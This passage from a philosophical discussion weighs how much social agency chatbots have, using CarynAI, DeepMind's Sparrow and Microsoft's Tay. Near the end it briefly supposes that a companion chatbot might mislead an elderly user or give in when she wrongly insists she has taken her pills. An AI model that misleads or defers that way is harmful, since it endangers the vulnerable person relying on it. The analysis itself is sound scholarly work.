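A companion chatbot that only talks would score low on most of these scales, although it may affect its user's life more than a reminder agent does. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, propose studying such systems by the kinds and degrees of agency they have. They give the example of CarynAI, a "virtual girlfriend" that an influencer modelled on herself and rented out at a dollar a minute. It had about a thousand customers in May 2023. They argue that asking whether CarynAI is really an agent, by a standard modelled on adult humans, distracts from asking how it affects the relationships around it.

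A system's agency can differ from one domain to another. A self-driving car may handle a motorway well but fail to recognise what pedestrians in a narrow street expect when an ambulance needs to pass. Such a car has more agency in moving through space than in dealing with people. A chatbot has more agency in dealing with people, since it can persuade, console or sell but has no body.

Symons and Abumusab conclude that chatbots have at least minimal social agency. They use three conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, the same ones that led Barandiaran and Almendros to call a language model an automaton. They argue that a chatbot is an individual because a conversation needs distinguishable speakers, and that it meets the asymmetry condition because its own constraints shape the exchange. They also argue that it follows norms, such as the 23 rules for conversation built into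 DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow.

The two verdicts differ mainly because they rest on different versions of the last condition. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to generate or sustain its own norms, but DeepMind wrote Sparrow's rules. Symons and Abumusab require only that the system regulate its activity by some norms. Their weaker condition is reasonable for studying social effects, because a chatbot can damage a marriage even when it follows someone else's rules. Meeting that condition does not show that a chatbot governs itself, and Symons and Abumusab do not claim that it does. They observe that the chatbots of the time could not change their goals or rethink the purposes of their actions. The chatbots could give reasons afterward, but arguably lacked an internal structure for reflecting on those reasons as an adult might.

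The observation about goals now needs qualifying, since some agents can edit files that describe their character and aims, but the distinction behind it still holds. Tay had a social effect large enough to make headlines around the world, and it may have done so by repeating what people told it to say.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a threshold so that people know when to keep a fail-safe. They agree that a standard based on human beings is too high, since it would exclude most animals. Suppose a family relies on a companion chatbot for an elderly mother. The chatbot's degree of social agency helps them judge how much it might comfort or mislead her. Whether they can leave it unsupervised depends on other things, such as whether it backs down when she insists she has already taken her pills.
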